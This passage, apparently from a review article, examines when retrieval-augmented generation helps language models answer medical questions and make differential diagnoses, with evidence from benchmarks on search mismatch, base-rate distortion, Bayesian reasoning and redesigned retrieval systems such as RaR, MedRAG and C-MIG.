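Retrieval doesn't reliably help with factual questions either. Nourbakhsh and colleagues scored written answers by how closely their wording matched a reference answer, which is only a rough measure of correctness. On expert questions about the research literature, searching PubMed raised the five models' scores by 2.3 to 7.1 points. On consumers' questions about medicines, no combination of model and document collection changed the score by as much as one point. Even a straightforward lookup may gain nothing from retrieval if the collection lacks the right document,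 and these collections held abstracts, textbooks and answers from health forums, but no dedicated set of drug labels.

*Low-energy small language models with retrieval-augmented generation can surpass large-model performance* scored diagnosis and treatment separately in rheumatology and found no obvious difference between them. It used F1, a score from 0 to 100% that penalizes both wrong suggestions and missing ones. Mixtral 8x7B got its best results with retrieval, at 72% for diagnosis and 73% for treatment. Without retrieval, Nemotron 70B scored 71% for diagnosis and Qwen-Turbo scored 72% for treatment.

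A cleaner test would have doctors label every question as recall or reasoning, then run each model with and without retrieval. In *Knowledge localization is associated with higher performance of domestic large language models*, two specialists sorted a Chinese radiation oncology exam into 346 questions that required a specific fact and 216 that required reasoning about a patient. The Chinese model Qwen scored 85% on the fact questions and 88% on the reasoning questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study did not compare results with and without retrieval, but it shows that reasoning about a case is not always harder for a model than recalling a fact.

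### Cases that someone has already published

*When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain on difficult cases. Its 639 questions come from published case reports, in which doctors describe unusual patients. Each question follows a patient to the point where standard guidelines no longer help, then asks for the next step, which may be a diagnosis, a test or a treatment. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly on its own and up to 82% with retrieved case reports.

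That removed more than half of a strong model's errors on the kind of case where retrieval is expected to fail. But the researchers had made the questions from reports that were among the 53,617 in the searched collection. They had changed details such as the patient's age, replaced medical terms with synonyms and added unrelated illnesses, but kept the answer the same. The search therefore only had to match each altered case to its original report, which already contained the answer.

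In effect, these are lookup questions presented as cases. A doctor whose patient closely resembles a published one could benefit in the same way. The result is much weaker evidence of how retrieval would help with a patient who has no published counterpart, or with a common illness that could have several causes. The models still made many errors even when the researchers gave them the original report. The test also relied heavily on GPT-5.2, which helped write the questions and graded the answers, though doctors agreed with 93% of the grades they checked.

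Lee and colleagues' result and the failure on consumers' medicine questions suggest that how much retrieval helps depends on whether some document contains the answer and whether the words in the question are enough to find it, more than on whether the question is about a fact or a case. Lookup questions usually meet both conditions, and a few cases do too.

### Changing the passages and the difficulty

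Even when retrieval finds the right document, the model may not use it properly. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested this on 100 yes/no/maybe questions about research findings, choosing only questions for which every search method had returned passages that another model judged sufficient. Llama 3.1 70B improved from 41% without passages to 66% with passages from a keyword search, but Qwen2.5 72B fell from 38% to 35%. When the researchers mixed in 20 unrelated documents, Llama's score dropped to 26%, well below its score without passages. None of these questions involved a patient, so models can have trouble using evidence outside diagnosis too.

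*CARE-RAG* (Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that varies both the passages provided and the amount of reasoning the questions require. The researchers wrote 33 questions about written exposure therapy, a short treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder with a detailed manual. The questions called for no reasoning, light reasoning or heavy reasoning. The researchers planned to ask each question once with the right passages, once with those passages mixed with misleading ones, and once with only plausible but wrong passages.

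This design could show directly whether good passages help less as a question demands more reasoning, but the published scores combine the conditions, which makes that comparison impossible. The results do show that multiple-choice scores can hide weaknesses. Thirteen of the 18 models in the results table answered every multiple-choice question correctly but scored between 50% and 90% on yes/no questions about the therapy's rules.

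Some models also got every simple control question right, but none did so on the reasoning questions. Many models answered, for example, that a therapist may give feedback on the patient's writing in the first session. Therapists typically do not comment on the content, but they may mention how long the patient wrote or whether the handwriting was legible. The two clinicians who reviewed the results called this a grey area and thought a model that failed the question might still behave properly in a therapy session. So the errors partly reflect ambiguous questions, and they concern following a manual rather than diagnosis.

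Difficulty had a much clearer effect on a system for diagnosing hip disease. Long, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Retrieval-augmented clinical decision support for structured hip-joint disease assessment*, gave DeepSeek-R1 passages from guidelines, research papers and textbooks on the hip. They tested it on written summaries of 74 real patients, each with one of five conditions. Before the test, three senior surgeons rated each case as easy, moderate or complex. An easy case had a typical presentation and clear imaging. In a complex case, the findings might fit several diseases, or the symptoms might not match the scans.

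The system correctly diagnosed 94.4% of the easy cases and 92.0% of the moderate ones, but only 46.2% of the complex ones. It got six of the 13 complex cases right, so its true rate on such cases could be anywhere from very poor to fairly good (95% confidence interval 14.8% to 77.5%). Senior surgeons also found the complex cases harder, but got 84.6% right, compared with 65.4% for doctors in training.

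All 74 cases were diagnostic, so the study does not compare diagnosis with lookup. It does suggest that a single accuracy figure for diagnosis can hide a steep drop. Finding a textbook description largely settles the diagnosis when the patient matches it, but if the findings fit several descriptions, the search can return all of them without showing which one is right. Long and colleagues did not test DeepSeek-R1 without retrieval, so it is unknown whether retrieval softened the drop or made it worse.

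### How rarely researchers test the search itself

Studies often lack this kind of comparison. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of retrieval systems in health care from January 2024 to May 2026. Only 47 (29.9%) evaluated the search separately from the final answer. The other 110 cannot show whether a wrong answer came from a failed search or from misuse of the retrieved passages.

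Checks on the link between the documents and the answer were just as rare. In 116 studies, nobody checked whether the retrieved text supported what the system wrote. Only 12 studies examined whether the cited sources were accurate and supported the answer. These shares may overstate how common such checks are, because Zhao and colleagues searched for papers that mentioned evaluation.

Most of the studies also tested systems only offline, on stored questions or cases. Only 17 (10.8%) went further, mostly by having people try the system in small pilots. Two were prospective clinical studies, and three covered systems already in real use.

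## Why does finding relevant text not yield a differential diagnosis?

Ranking passages by their similarity to a query is only a small part of building a differential diagnosis. A strong language model can do some of the rest, but no model can use a finding that nobody has checked.

### Patients and textbooks use different words

Patients describe their symptoms, but the most useful passage may be about a disease they have never heard of. *RAR²* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a baby with weak arms and legs that won't move. The helpful text is about infant botulism, in which a bacterial toxin causes paralysis, but nothing in the parent's description points the search directly to that name.

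*R2MED* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this mismatch hurts a search, using 876 queries in eight sets and the documents that a good search should return for each. In most retrieval tests, a query and its documents share words or have an obvious connection, but in R2MED they are connected by an answer that the query leaves unstated. For an exam vignette, for instance, the right documents are textbook passages that support the diagnosis.

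The researchers scored each search with a measure called nDCG@10 (normalized discounted cumulative gain). It gives credit for relevant documents in the top ten results, and more credit the higher they appear. *DecisionRank* (2026) sets out the formula, which in simplified notation is:

$$\text{nDCG@10}=\frac{1}{\text{IDCG@10}}\sum_{r=1}^{10}\frac{g_r}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

Here *g* is the relevance of the document at rank *r*, with 0 for an irrelevant one. IDCG@10 is the same sum for the best possible ranking, so a perfect search scores 1, or 100 on R2MED's scale. If only one document is relevant, the search scores 100 if it ranks that document first, 63 if second, 50 if third, 29 if tenth and 0 if lower.

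NV-Embed-v2, the best of 15 search systems, averaged 31.4, compared with 63.2 on a standard collection of general search tasks. The table compares this system with a plain keyword search and with a version that first had OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini answer the question, then added that answer to the search.

| What the search had to find | Keyword search | NV-Embed-v2 | NV-Embed-v2 with o3-mini |
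|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook passages supporting a diagnosis | 2.6 | 16.7 | 40.3 |
| Wikipedia passages supporting the choice of test | 0.7 | 10.9 | 29.0 |
| Research articles supporting a treatment | 23.7 | 44.1 | 49.0 |
| Published cases with the same diagnosis | 21.7 | 39.9 | 50.9 |
| Cases from a consultation website with the same diagnosis | 12.0 | 14.8 | 20.5 |
| Average of all eight sets | 15.1 | 31.4 | 41.4 |

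The average is a little misleading because it includes forum questions about biology and bioinformatics. Searching for textbook support for a diagnosis was much harder than one would expect from the average. A keyword search scored only 2.6, which means the vignettes shared almost no distinctive words with the right passages. Searches about treatment did far better using the original wording of the questions, perhaps because those questions more often name the disease.

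In another of the study's experiments, GPT-4o supplied the missing words by writing an imaginary document that answered each question, and the keyword search used that text. The search's average score rose from 15.1 to 37.7, higher than any of the 15 systems achieved with the original queries. The document collection and search method did not change, so the improvement came from GPT-4o's text.

How much retrieval helps depends on the model's own diagnostic ability. Zhang and colleagues compared six models and found that those that named the right answer more often also produced better searches. Because search works best when the model already has the right disease as a candidate, it cannot be the main source of that candidate.

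R2MED probably exaggerates the advantage of searching with an answer. The researchers found some of the relevant documents by searching with the correct answer, and they gave GPT-4o that answer when it judged relevance, so a passage about a dangerous alternative would probably count as irrelevant. A high score therefore shows that a search can find text about the correct diagnosis, but a differential diagnosis also requires the alternatives.

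Search technology has also improved since the original test, and 31.4 is no longer the top score on R2MED. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) lists a newer search model that scores 42.9 on its own and 52.3 when a second model reorders its results. Mismatched wording is still a serious obstacle.

Poor searches also affect the final answers. When Xu and colleagues gave the small model Qwen2.5-7B passages retrieved by searching with the user's question, its accuracy stayed the same or fell on most of their question sets. Accuracy was 4.8 points higher on average when the model first reasoned about what it might need to know and the software searched with that reasoning. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that conventional RAG missed most of the facts needed for exam vignettes.

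### A relevant passage can fit every candidate

Suppose someone's chest hurts when she breathes in. She may have a strained muscle, pneumonia or a clot in the lungs. A good search could return three accurate passages, each explaining that one of these conditions causes pain on breathing. All three are relevant, but they don't help her tell which condition she has.

Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions by Discrimination*, define the kind of text that would help. They call it differential evidence, meaning evidence that supports one option more strongly than its competitors. If *s(e, o)* is how strongly a piece of evidence *e* supports an option *o*, then ideal differential evidence for option *i* satisfies:

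$$s(e,o_i)>s(e,o_k)\quad\text{for every other option }k$$

Cosine similarity does not compare candidate diseases, because it ignores what a passage implies about the other candidates. A passage that mentions five of the patient's symptoms can rank first even if every candidate disease causes all five, while a passage about one distinguishing sign may rank much lower. Retrieving more passages about shared symptoms makes an answer longer and better referenced but does not change the order of the candidates.

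There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. Xiao and colleagues report that models did better on exam questions when given short statements of how the answer options differ than when given the raw retrieved passages. However, another language model wrote those statements and could have added facts from its own training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval. The exam also supplied the options to compare.

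The sharp drop in accuracy on complex cases that Long and colleagues found in hip disease is consistent with this explanation.

### Search results carry no base rates

When the findings fit several conditions equally well, the most common condition is the most likely, but the similarity score used to rank passages does not account for how common a disease is. A textbook may well devote more pages to lung clots than to strained chest muscles, although far more people have strained muscles. A retrieved passage may say that a condition is common, and the model can use this, but the ranking does not ensure that such a passage appears.

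The distortion is probably worse in collections of published cases. Doctors have traditionally written case reports about rare or unusual patients, and *Medical case reports in the age of genomic medicine* notes that a report's value depends partly on how exceptional the case is. *Evaluating Rare Disease Diagnostic Performance in Symptom Checkers* (2025) says that reports of common diseases are scarce and that case reports do not adequately represent typical patients.

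*A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares 360 published radiology teaching cases with 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital. Each set has 40 cases from each of nine subspecialties. Rare diseases accounted for 45.6% of the teaching cases and 8.6% of the routine ones.

If a system treated the mix of teaching cases as a guide to how common diseases are, it would greatly overestimate the odds of a rare disease:

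$$\frac{164/196}{31/329}\approx 8.9$$

The estimated distortion is the ratio of rare to common diseases in the teaching cases divided by the same ratio in the hospital. The true distortion could be smaller or larger because the researchers classified the two sets using different lists of rare diseases, one American and one Chinese, and the patients came from different countries.

Other collections also skew toward rare diseases. *Mind the Rarities* (2026) describes 6,354 published skin cases covering 2,101 conditions, 1,277 of which appear only once. Basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, is the most frequent diagnosis but accounts for just 86 cases, or 1.4%. Of the 957 published diagnostic cases in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025), 491 involve a rare disease. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that in test sets built from case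 reports, the number of cases available for a disease does not reflect how common it is.

The bias can also run the other way, toward common diseases. *Evo-RAD* (Xia, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that diagnose rare eye diseases by retrieving similar retinal images. These systems often return common diseases that look similar, because rare diseases are scarce in clinical image collections. How often a disease appears in a collection depends on who assembled it and why, and may have little to do with how likely the patient is to have it.

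None of these studies measured whether retrieval makes a model diagnose too many rare diseases. A strong model has learned from its training that muscle strain is common, and it may correct for an odd set of search results. But Wu and colleagues found that the choice of cases changes how good models appear. Given only the patient's history, nine of their ten models scored higher on rare diseases than on common ones in the teaching cases, while seven of the ten did better on common diseases in the hospital cases. A developer who tests a system only on published cases could therefore misjudge how it would handle ordinary patients.

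### Retrieved text can displace a correct diagnosis

Retrieved text can lead a model to drop a correct diagnosis that the system already has. *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and Differential Diagnosis with Knowledge Graphs* (Feto, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) reports what looks like an example. The researchers built a system that interprets blood counts in two stages. First, a classifier, a program that assigns each case to one of 103 diseases, made its predictions. A search then retrieved three of 19 reference descriptions of blood-count patterns, which the researchers had drawn from British clinical guidance, and GPT-4o mini wrote a differential diagnosis from these descriptions and the classifier's top three predictions.

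The classifier ranked the true disease first in 88 of the 96 usable outputs (91.7%), but the written differential mentioned it in only 69 (71.9%). So in at least 19 cases, GPT-4o mini received the correct diagnosis as the classifier's first choice and left it out.

The citations were little help in spotting this. Almost all outputs (97.9%) cited retrieved evidence, and GPT-4o, which graded the text, gave nearly the same average score for use of evidence when the classifier was right (3.60 out of 5) as when it was wrong (3.63). The second average covers only eight cases, but the result illustrates how an answer can follow its sources and still give the wrong diagnosis.

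Feto and colleagues attribute the lost diagnoses mainly to retrieved descriptions that supported an alternative, which the model then ranked above the classifier's answer. This is plausible because 19 descriptions could not cover 103 diseases, so for many cases the search had no correct description to return and returned the nearest ones instead.

However, it is unclear how much of the drop from 91.7% to 71.9% was due to retrieval, because the researchers never ran GPT-4o mini without the retrieved descriptions. The model might have rejected some correct predictions anyway. They also converted the numerical blood results into words for the model, which lost information. The cases were simulations based on only five patients per disease, and the classifier had trained on simulations of the same kind, so its 91.7% score is weak evidence of how well it would do with real patients.

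Kim and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.4 did worse on the JAMA cases with retrieval than without it is cleaner evidence of harm.

A single misleading finding can change a model's diagnosis. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models published cases one finding at a time, with ten possible diagnoses. In 318 cases, the researchers inserted an extra finding that pointed either weakly or strongly to a wrong diagnosis. The strong version lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than the weak one. Models still gave the wrong diagnosis extra weight after seeing all the genuine findings. The misleading finding did some harm even when it came after the evidence had ruled out every alternative.

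The inserted text looked like information about the patient, which a doctor would also take seriously. A passage from a reference book should carry less weight, because it describes a disease rather than the patient. Feto and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that models reliably make this distinction.

### A search cannot report what nobody has checked

A system could solve all of these problems and still lack the one fact that matters. For the woman whose chest hurts when she breathes in, this example uses invented numbers and assumes that the only possible causes are muscle strain, pneumonia and a lung clot.

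| | Muscle strain | Pneumonia | Lung clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Chance of pain on breathing with this condition | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Probability once she mentions the pain | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Chance of a swollen leg with this condition | 2% | 2% | 30% |
| Probability if her leg is swollen | 47% | 9% | 44% |
| Probability if her leg is not swollen | 81% | 15% | 4% |

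Under Bayes' rule, each condition's revised probability is its current probability times the chance of the finding with that condition, divided by the sum of these products for all three conditions. The pain on breathing she described is a real symptom, but its chance is 0.6 with every condition, so the 0.6 cancels out and the probabilities stay the same.

A swollen leg is different, because a clot often forms in a leg vein before it travels to the lungs. The calculation for the lung clot is:

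$$\frac{0.05\times0.30}{0.80\times0.02+0.15\times0.02+0.05\times0.30}=\frac{0.015}{0.034}\approx 0.44$$

The probability of a clot rises from 5% to 44%, and she now needs urgent tests. (The calculation treats the pain and the swelling as independent within each condition, which real findings often are not.)

If she types only "my chest hurts when I breathe in", a good search may return accurate texts on all three conditions, and the one on lung clots may list leg swelling as a warning sign. But the texts can't show whether her leg is swollen, so someone has to ask her or look. Patients often leave out such details because they see no connection. A model that treats an unmentioned sign as absent would estimate the probability of a clot at 4%, when the correct probability might be 44%.

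The example also shows that the most useful question can be one that removes little uncertainty. By Willis's entropy measure, the doctor starts with 0.88 bits of uncertainty. If the leg turns out to be swollen, uncertainty rises to 1.34 bits, because strain and clot become almost equally likely. Only 3.4% of such patients would have a swollen leg, so the question removes 0.04 bits on average. A program that chose questions purely by the expected reduction in uncertainty might never ask about the leg, but a doctor asks because missing a clot could be fatal.

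There is experimental evidence that gathering findings can be the main obstacle to diagnosis. *DynamicDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turned published case reports with patient videos into 71 neurological consultations. Five models watched each video, asked about the patient's history, ordered tests and gave a diagnosis. They obtained few of the test results that had settled the original cases. GPT-5.6-luna got 28.9% of them and Qwen3.8-flash got 16.3%. When the researchers supplied those results, accuracy rose by 39.4 to 59.2 percentage points, reaching between 73.2% and 93.0%.

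Supplying only the decisive results made the task easier in another way, by revealing which tests mattered and leaving out the uninformative ones. The researchers also had to fill in results for tests that the original doctors had not ordered. Those choices probably inflate the gain, but they are unlikely to account for all of it, since every model gained at least 39 points.

Retrieval helped indirectly in this study. A literature search on the sign visible in the video added possible causes to the models' lists, and the models then ordered more of the right tests. Part of the benefit came simply from having a longer list. Similarly, a passage on lung clots could prompt a system to ask about leg swelling. Retrieval is therefore useful for choosing questions, provided the system can ask them and wait for the answers.

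### Can a capable model do the reasoning itself?

One could accept all this and still argue that it hardly matters, because a capable model has already learned which diseases are common and which findings distinguish them. On this view, the model can generate the candidate diagnoses and the questions, so retrieval only has to supply facts, as it does for a drug dose.

Good evidence supports this argument. The strongest models often diagnose well without search, even when they have to question a simulated patient, as in Fang and colleagues' *KlinikeBench*. In R2MED, o3-mini's reasoning more than doubled the score for finding textbook passages that support a diagnosis. In this arrangement, though, the differential diagnosis comes from the model, and retrieval adds detail about diseases the model has already considered.

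Feng and colleagues tested whether models weigh evidence reliably as it arrives, using 1,050 cases. After each finding, a model could wait for more or commit to a diagnosis, which ended the case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash committed before the evidence was sufficient in 24.6% of cases, and the small Qwen3-8B did so in 99.1%. Larger models that avoided this error often kept waiting after they had enough evidence.

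Extended reasoning made the timing worse. With it switched on, each of seven models committed to an answer too early in at least 94% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. Reasoning at length about two or three findings may lead a model to treat them as enough.

Lack of medical knowledge does not explain these errors. When the models had not yet committed to a diagnosis by the time the evidence became sufficient, they gave the correct one an average probability of 70% to 86%. Making the models wait until that point raised accuracy by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points in the cases where they had originally committed too early. Retrieving more documents would not have stopped them from committing too early. Rearranging the early findings also changed the diagnosis, or whether the model gave one, in 29.0% to 52.9% of comparisons.

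These results depend on three language models' judgments of when the evidence was sufficient, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed. The nine models tested also did not include the strongest commercial ones, which may time their decisions better.

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) found related problems with intensive care records. When models changed their estimates after seeing their previous judgement, the change increased the error more often than it reduced it. The models also reacted more strongly to signs that a patient's breathing was getting worse than to equally strong signs that it was improving. Raising the stated earlier risk from 10% to 90%, with the current evidence unchanged, moved their estimates by 26.2 percentage points. Some movement may be reasonable because an earlier estimate can reflect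 information missing from the current evidence, so the increase in error after seeing a previous judgement is stronger evidence of a fault.

In *MoBayes*, Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026) had a separate program do the probability calculations. The language model only turns the patient's replies into structured findings and phrases the next question. The program updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, chooses what to ask and stops when one disease is likely enough. With 50 simulated patients, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro working alone each put the right disease first in 60% of cases. The much cheaper GPT-5.4-nano did so in 78% when paired with the program.

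The program had an advantage in that comparison because it had learned its base rates and likelihoods from about a million records in the same artificial data set as the test patients. The researchers therefore ran another test in which all these numbers came from a frontier model. A cheap model paired with the program then matched the frontier model's accuracy on the cases where each gave a diagnosis, at about a tenth of the price per unit of text. Much of the original advantage may therefore have come from better numbers rather than better reasoning. Unlike a language model, the program also cannot suggest a disease that is missing from its list.

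Retrieval might provide better numbers. "How often do patients with a lung clot have a swollen leg?" is a lookup question, and a published study may contain the answer. But the figure still has to apply to the patient. A study of people already in hospital could overstate how often the sign appears in people with small clots who have just called their family doctor.

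## Which changes to retrieval improve diagnosis?

Several redesigned retrieval systems diagnose better than conventional RAG, but most change more than the search. They also give the model extra reasoning, comparisons written by another model, or new facts about the patient, each of which can improve a diagnosis without retrieved documents. Researchers can credit retrieval with a gain only if they also test a model that gets the same extra help but does not search, and few do.

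### Reasoning before and between searches

One simple change is to have the model reason before it searches, as in Xu and colleagues' RAR² method. A keyword search uses this reasoning to rank passages from 30.4 million documents, and the model answers from the top 32. Kim and colleagues use a closely related method, query reformulation, which searches with the model's first answer.

Across six sets of multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.2% without retrieval, 46.5% with plain retrieval and 54.3% with RAR². Much of that gain could come from the reasoning itself, since HuatuoGPT-o1, a model of the same size trained for medical reasoning, averaged 54.2% without retrieval.

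Xu and colleagues then trained their model to reason and search better. They generated several lines of reasoning for each practice question and marked each line as good only if it led to the right answer both directly and after a search. They also sorted sample answers into right and wrong. Training on these examples raised the average to 60.5%. The improvement ranged from 2.0 points on MedMCQA to 11.5 on MedQA, which had supplied the training questions. Every version in this comparison used retrieval, so it is unclear how well the trained model would do without it.

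A more elaborate system, RaR (radiology Retrieval and Reasoning), searches repeatedly. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 25 models on 104 written radiology questions. One model first reduces the question to its key terms. The system then researches each answer option separately on Radiopaedia, a peer-reviewed radiology reference, and refines its searches when needed. GPT-4o mini writes a report of the evidence for and against each option. The model being tested then uses the report to choose an answer.

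| Model | Alone | Conventional RAG | RaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 47% | 51% | 66% |
| Mistral Large | 72% | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 79% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 80% | 88% |
| o3 | 86% | 85% | 88% |
| Average of all 25 | 67% | 69% | 75% |

For the six largest models combined, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5 answered seven more questions correctly with RaR, which is also too few to rule out chance.

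Good retrieval seems to explain much of RaR's average gain. A radiologist judged the retrieved material relevant, with nothing incorrect or off-topic, for only 48 of the 104 questions. On those 48, average accuracy rose from 68% to 81%. The published figures imply a rise of only about three points on the other 56. The same radiologist scored 51% unaided and 68% with RaR's reports, so the reports contained information a person could use too. The radiologist may also have done better the second time because they had already seen the questions.

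RaR needs a list of answer options to research, so for a real patient some other step would have to propose those options. It is also slow, averaging 324 seconds per response, compared with 54 without retrieval.

### Evidence that separates the candidates

RaR collects evidence for and against each option, but it may still fit several of them. Xiao and colleagues tried to supply only evidence that favours one option over the others. In their method, GPT-5 mini picks out the most important findings in a case, and software searches textbooks for passages that mention both a finding and an answer option. GPT-5 mini then writes a short statement for each option, giving the conditions that best distinguish it from the rest. A different model reads the statements and answers the question. The researchers never show GPT-5 mini the full case and the options together, to reduce the risk that it gives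 away the answer.

The table shows average accuracy for five models on three sets of exam questions.

| What the models did | MedQA | MedBullets | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered immediately | 63.4% | 50.1% | 16.0% |
| Reasoned step by step | 71.6% | 55.7% | 17.9% |
| Reasoned with the raw textbook passages | 66.4% | 49.3% | 18.1% |
| Reasoned with differential evidence | 75.5% | 61.2% | 20.4% |

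On MedQA, reasoning alone added about eight points, and adding differential evidence statements gained another four. The models did worse with the raw passages than with reasoning alone, even though the statements were drawn from those passages. The passages averaged 677 words per question, compared with 109 for the statements.

Some of those four points may come from GPT-5 mini's own knowledge rather than retrieval, since the search found no passage for about a fifth of the MedQA questions. The researchers also had GPT-5 mini write general notes on each option without the textbooks. Models that answered immediately averaged 64.7% on MedQA with these notes, compared with 71.3% with differential evidence. But the instructions for the general notes did not ask GPT-5 mini to contrast the options. A better test would have it contrast them without the passages.

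Another approach prepares the contrasts between similar diseases in advance. In *MedRAG*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a knowledge graph, a database of linked items, from patient records. It groups diseases that look alike and links each one to its symptoms and other features. A language model then adds features that help tell similar diseases apart. Software matches a new patient's description to the group with the most similar features and retrieves the distinguishing features of every disease in that group. The diagnosing model receives these features and the records of similar patients.

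The graph also suggests which question to ask next. The system scores each feature by how few diseases it is linked to:

$$\text{score}(f)=\frac{n-1}{d(f)}$$

Here *n* is the number of features in the graph and *d(f)* is the number of links feature *f* has. "Pain in the lower back" fits many conditions, so it scores lower than "pain worsens while walking", which fits fewer. A feature linked to two diseases scores five times as high as one linked to ten. The formula does not account for how dangerous a disease is, so a rare warning sign would rank highly only if it had few links.

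The researchers tested MedRAG on chronic pain patients from a Singapore hospital, with 33 possible diagnoses. Llama 3.1 8B diagnosed 43.4% correctly with step-by-step reasoning and similar patients' records, and 66.0% when it also had the graph. GPT-4o improved from 60.4% to 73.2%. These gains are large, but the test may have included only 53 patients, since Llama's percentages match 23 and 35 correct diagnoses out of 53. On DDXPlus, a much larger set of simulated patients, MedRAG scored 68.0%, barely ahead of the best competing retrieval method at 66.8%.

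Both versions of Llama could reason and see similar records, so the graph itself appears responsible for the gain on chronic pain. The graph partly supplied a language model's knowledge in an organized form, so the gain can't be credited to documents alone. The records may also have helped in ways that had little to do with the patient. Even randomly chosen records gave better results than none, perhaps because they showed the model which diagnoses the hospital used.

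The researchers estimated the value of follow-up questions by hiding key findings from the patients' descriptions and then restoring them, as if the patients had answered. Accuracy rose from 52.8% with all of these findings hidden to 66.0% with none hidden, because the system had more information about each patient. The graph can help choose what to ask, but the test did not measure whether real patients would understand the questions or answer them correctly.

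A model's own mistakes can also show which diagnoses it needs help telling apart. In *MedExpMem*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had image-reading models diagnose 6,228 published radiology cases. After each mistake, the model received an expert's discussion of the case and wrote a note on how to tell its wrong answer from the right one. It then went through the cases again with the notes available and revised the notes. For a new patient, the system retrieves notes about the diagnoses under consideration.

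In one test case, a fetus had a brain malformation and kidney cysts, which fit both Goldston syndrome and Meckel–Gruber syndrome. Without a note, the model focused on the shared findings and chose Meckel–Gruber. According to the retrieved note, the findings favour Goldston, the correct diagnosis, when extra fingers or toes, a cleft palate and a particular skull defect are all absent. A search for text resembling the fetus's abnormalities could easily fail to show that the absent features mattered.

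On 227 newer cases, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 69.6% alone, 72.4% with articles from PubMed and 74.5% with its notes. Ordinary literature retrieval therefore helped somewhat, with only about five fewer correct diagnoses than with the notes. All seven models tested did better with notes than alone, by 1.7 to 7.0 points. Adding the notes corrected 9.7% of Qwen's diagnoses but introduced errors in another 4.8% that had been right.

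The notes had an advantage over PubMed because they came from expert discussions of thousands of similar cases. Searching those discussions directly would be a fairer comparison, because it would show whether the benefit came from the notes' "A or B?" format or from a more suitable collection.

### Training a model to make useful searches

Developers can also train a model to search better by rewarding searches that help. In Miao, Zeng and colleagues' *C-MIG* (2026), a model may search and summarize the results up to three times before it gives a diagnosis. During training, a second model estimates how likely the correct diagnosis is with and without the new information. For a summary, in simplified notation, the gain is:

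$$\text{gain}=\log P(\text{correct diagnosis}\mid\text{case, summary})-\log P(\text{correct diagnosis}\mid\text{case})$$

If a summary raises this probability from 10% to 30%, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. A summary that lowers it gets no reward. Searches get a similar reward for improving on earlier rounds. The second model is needed only in training, when the correct diagnosis is known.

The researchers scored each diagnosis by averaging a strict-match score with one that gives credit for closely related diseases. On cases like those used in training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.0 with C-MIG and 54.5 with the strongest earlier training method. On three other sets of questions, the two methods averaged 15.2 and 14.0, respectively. The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without this training, scored 32.5 on the first set but averaged 21.8 on the others. C-MIG therefore seems to have helped the small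 model much more with the conditions in its training data than with other cases.

This comparison provides unusually direct evidence that finding the right document is not enough. The researchers trained one version of a smaller model with a reward for retrieving documents that named the correct diagnosis. By the end of training, it found such documents 51.5% of the time and diagnosed 51.8% of cases correctly. A version rewarded only for its final answer and format found them 40.3% of the time but diagnosed almost as many cases correctly (51.3%). With C-MIG, the model found them 50.8% of the time and diagnosed 55.8% of cases correctly. All the trained models could search, so the comparison does not show how well an equally trained model would diagnose without documents.

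### Why rare diseases suit retrieval

The case for retrieval in diagnosis is strongest for rare diseases, because the necessary facts are obscure. Researchers have described more than 7,000 rare diseases, and *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* notes that comparing a patient's findings with thousands of possibilities often takes more knowledge than one clinician has. Researchers also discover 260 to 280 rare genetic diseases a year, according to *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), and a model cannot have learned about those described after its training.

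The findings are often easier to search for, too, because specialists can record them in a standard vocabulary, the Human Phenotype Ontology, which databases also use to describe diseases. This largely removes the mismatch between a patient's words and a textbook's. Exomiser matches coded findings in this way, and it outperformed the language models that Reese and colleagues tested. That result supports using lookup to diagnose rare diseases, but not necessarily giving retrieved passages to a language model.

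Zhao, Wu and colleagues built DeepRare, which combines both approaches. A language model coordinates about 40 specialized tools to rank possible diseases. DeepRare can work from ordinary notes, coded findings or genetic data, and covers 3,134 diseases. LabMedica's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection* reports that the researchers first evaluated it on 6,401 cases and that it can identify rare diseases earlier and more accurately than experienced clinicians.

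Ten specialists also checked DeepRare's references in 180 cases and rated them 95.4% accurate on average, according to *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). That figure doesn't measure diagnostic accuracy. Genetic analysis and the model's own reasoning may also account for part of DeepRare's success. DeepRare's clinical impact is still unproven, according to BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026).

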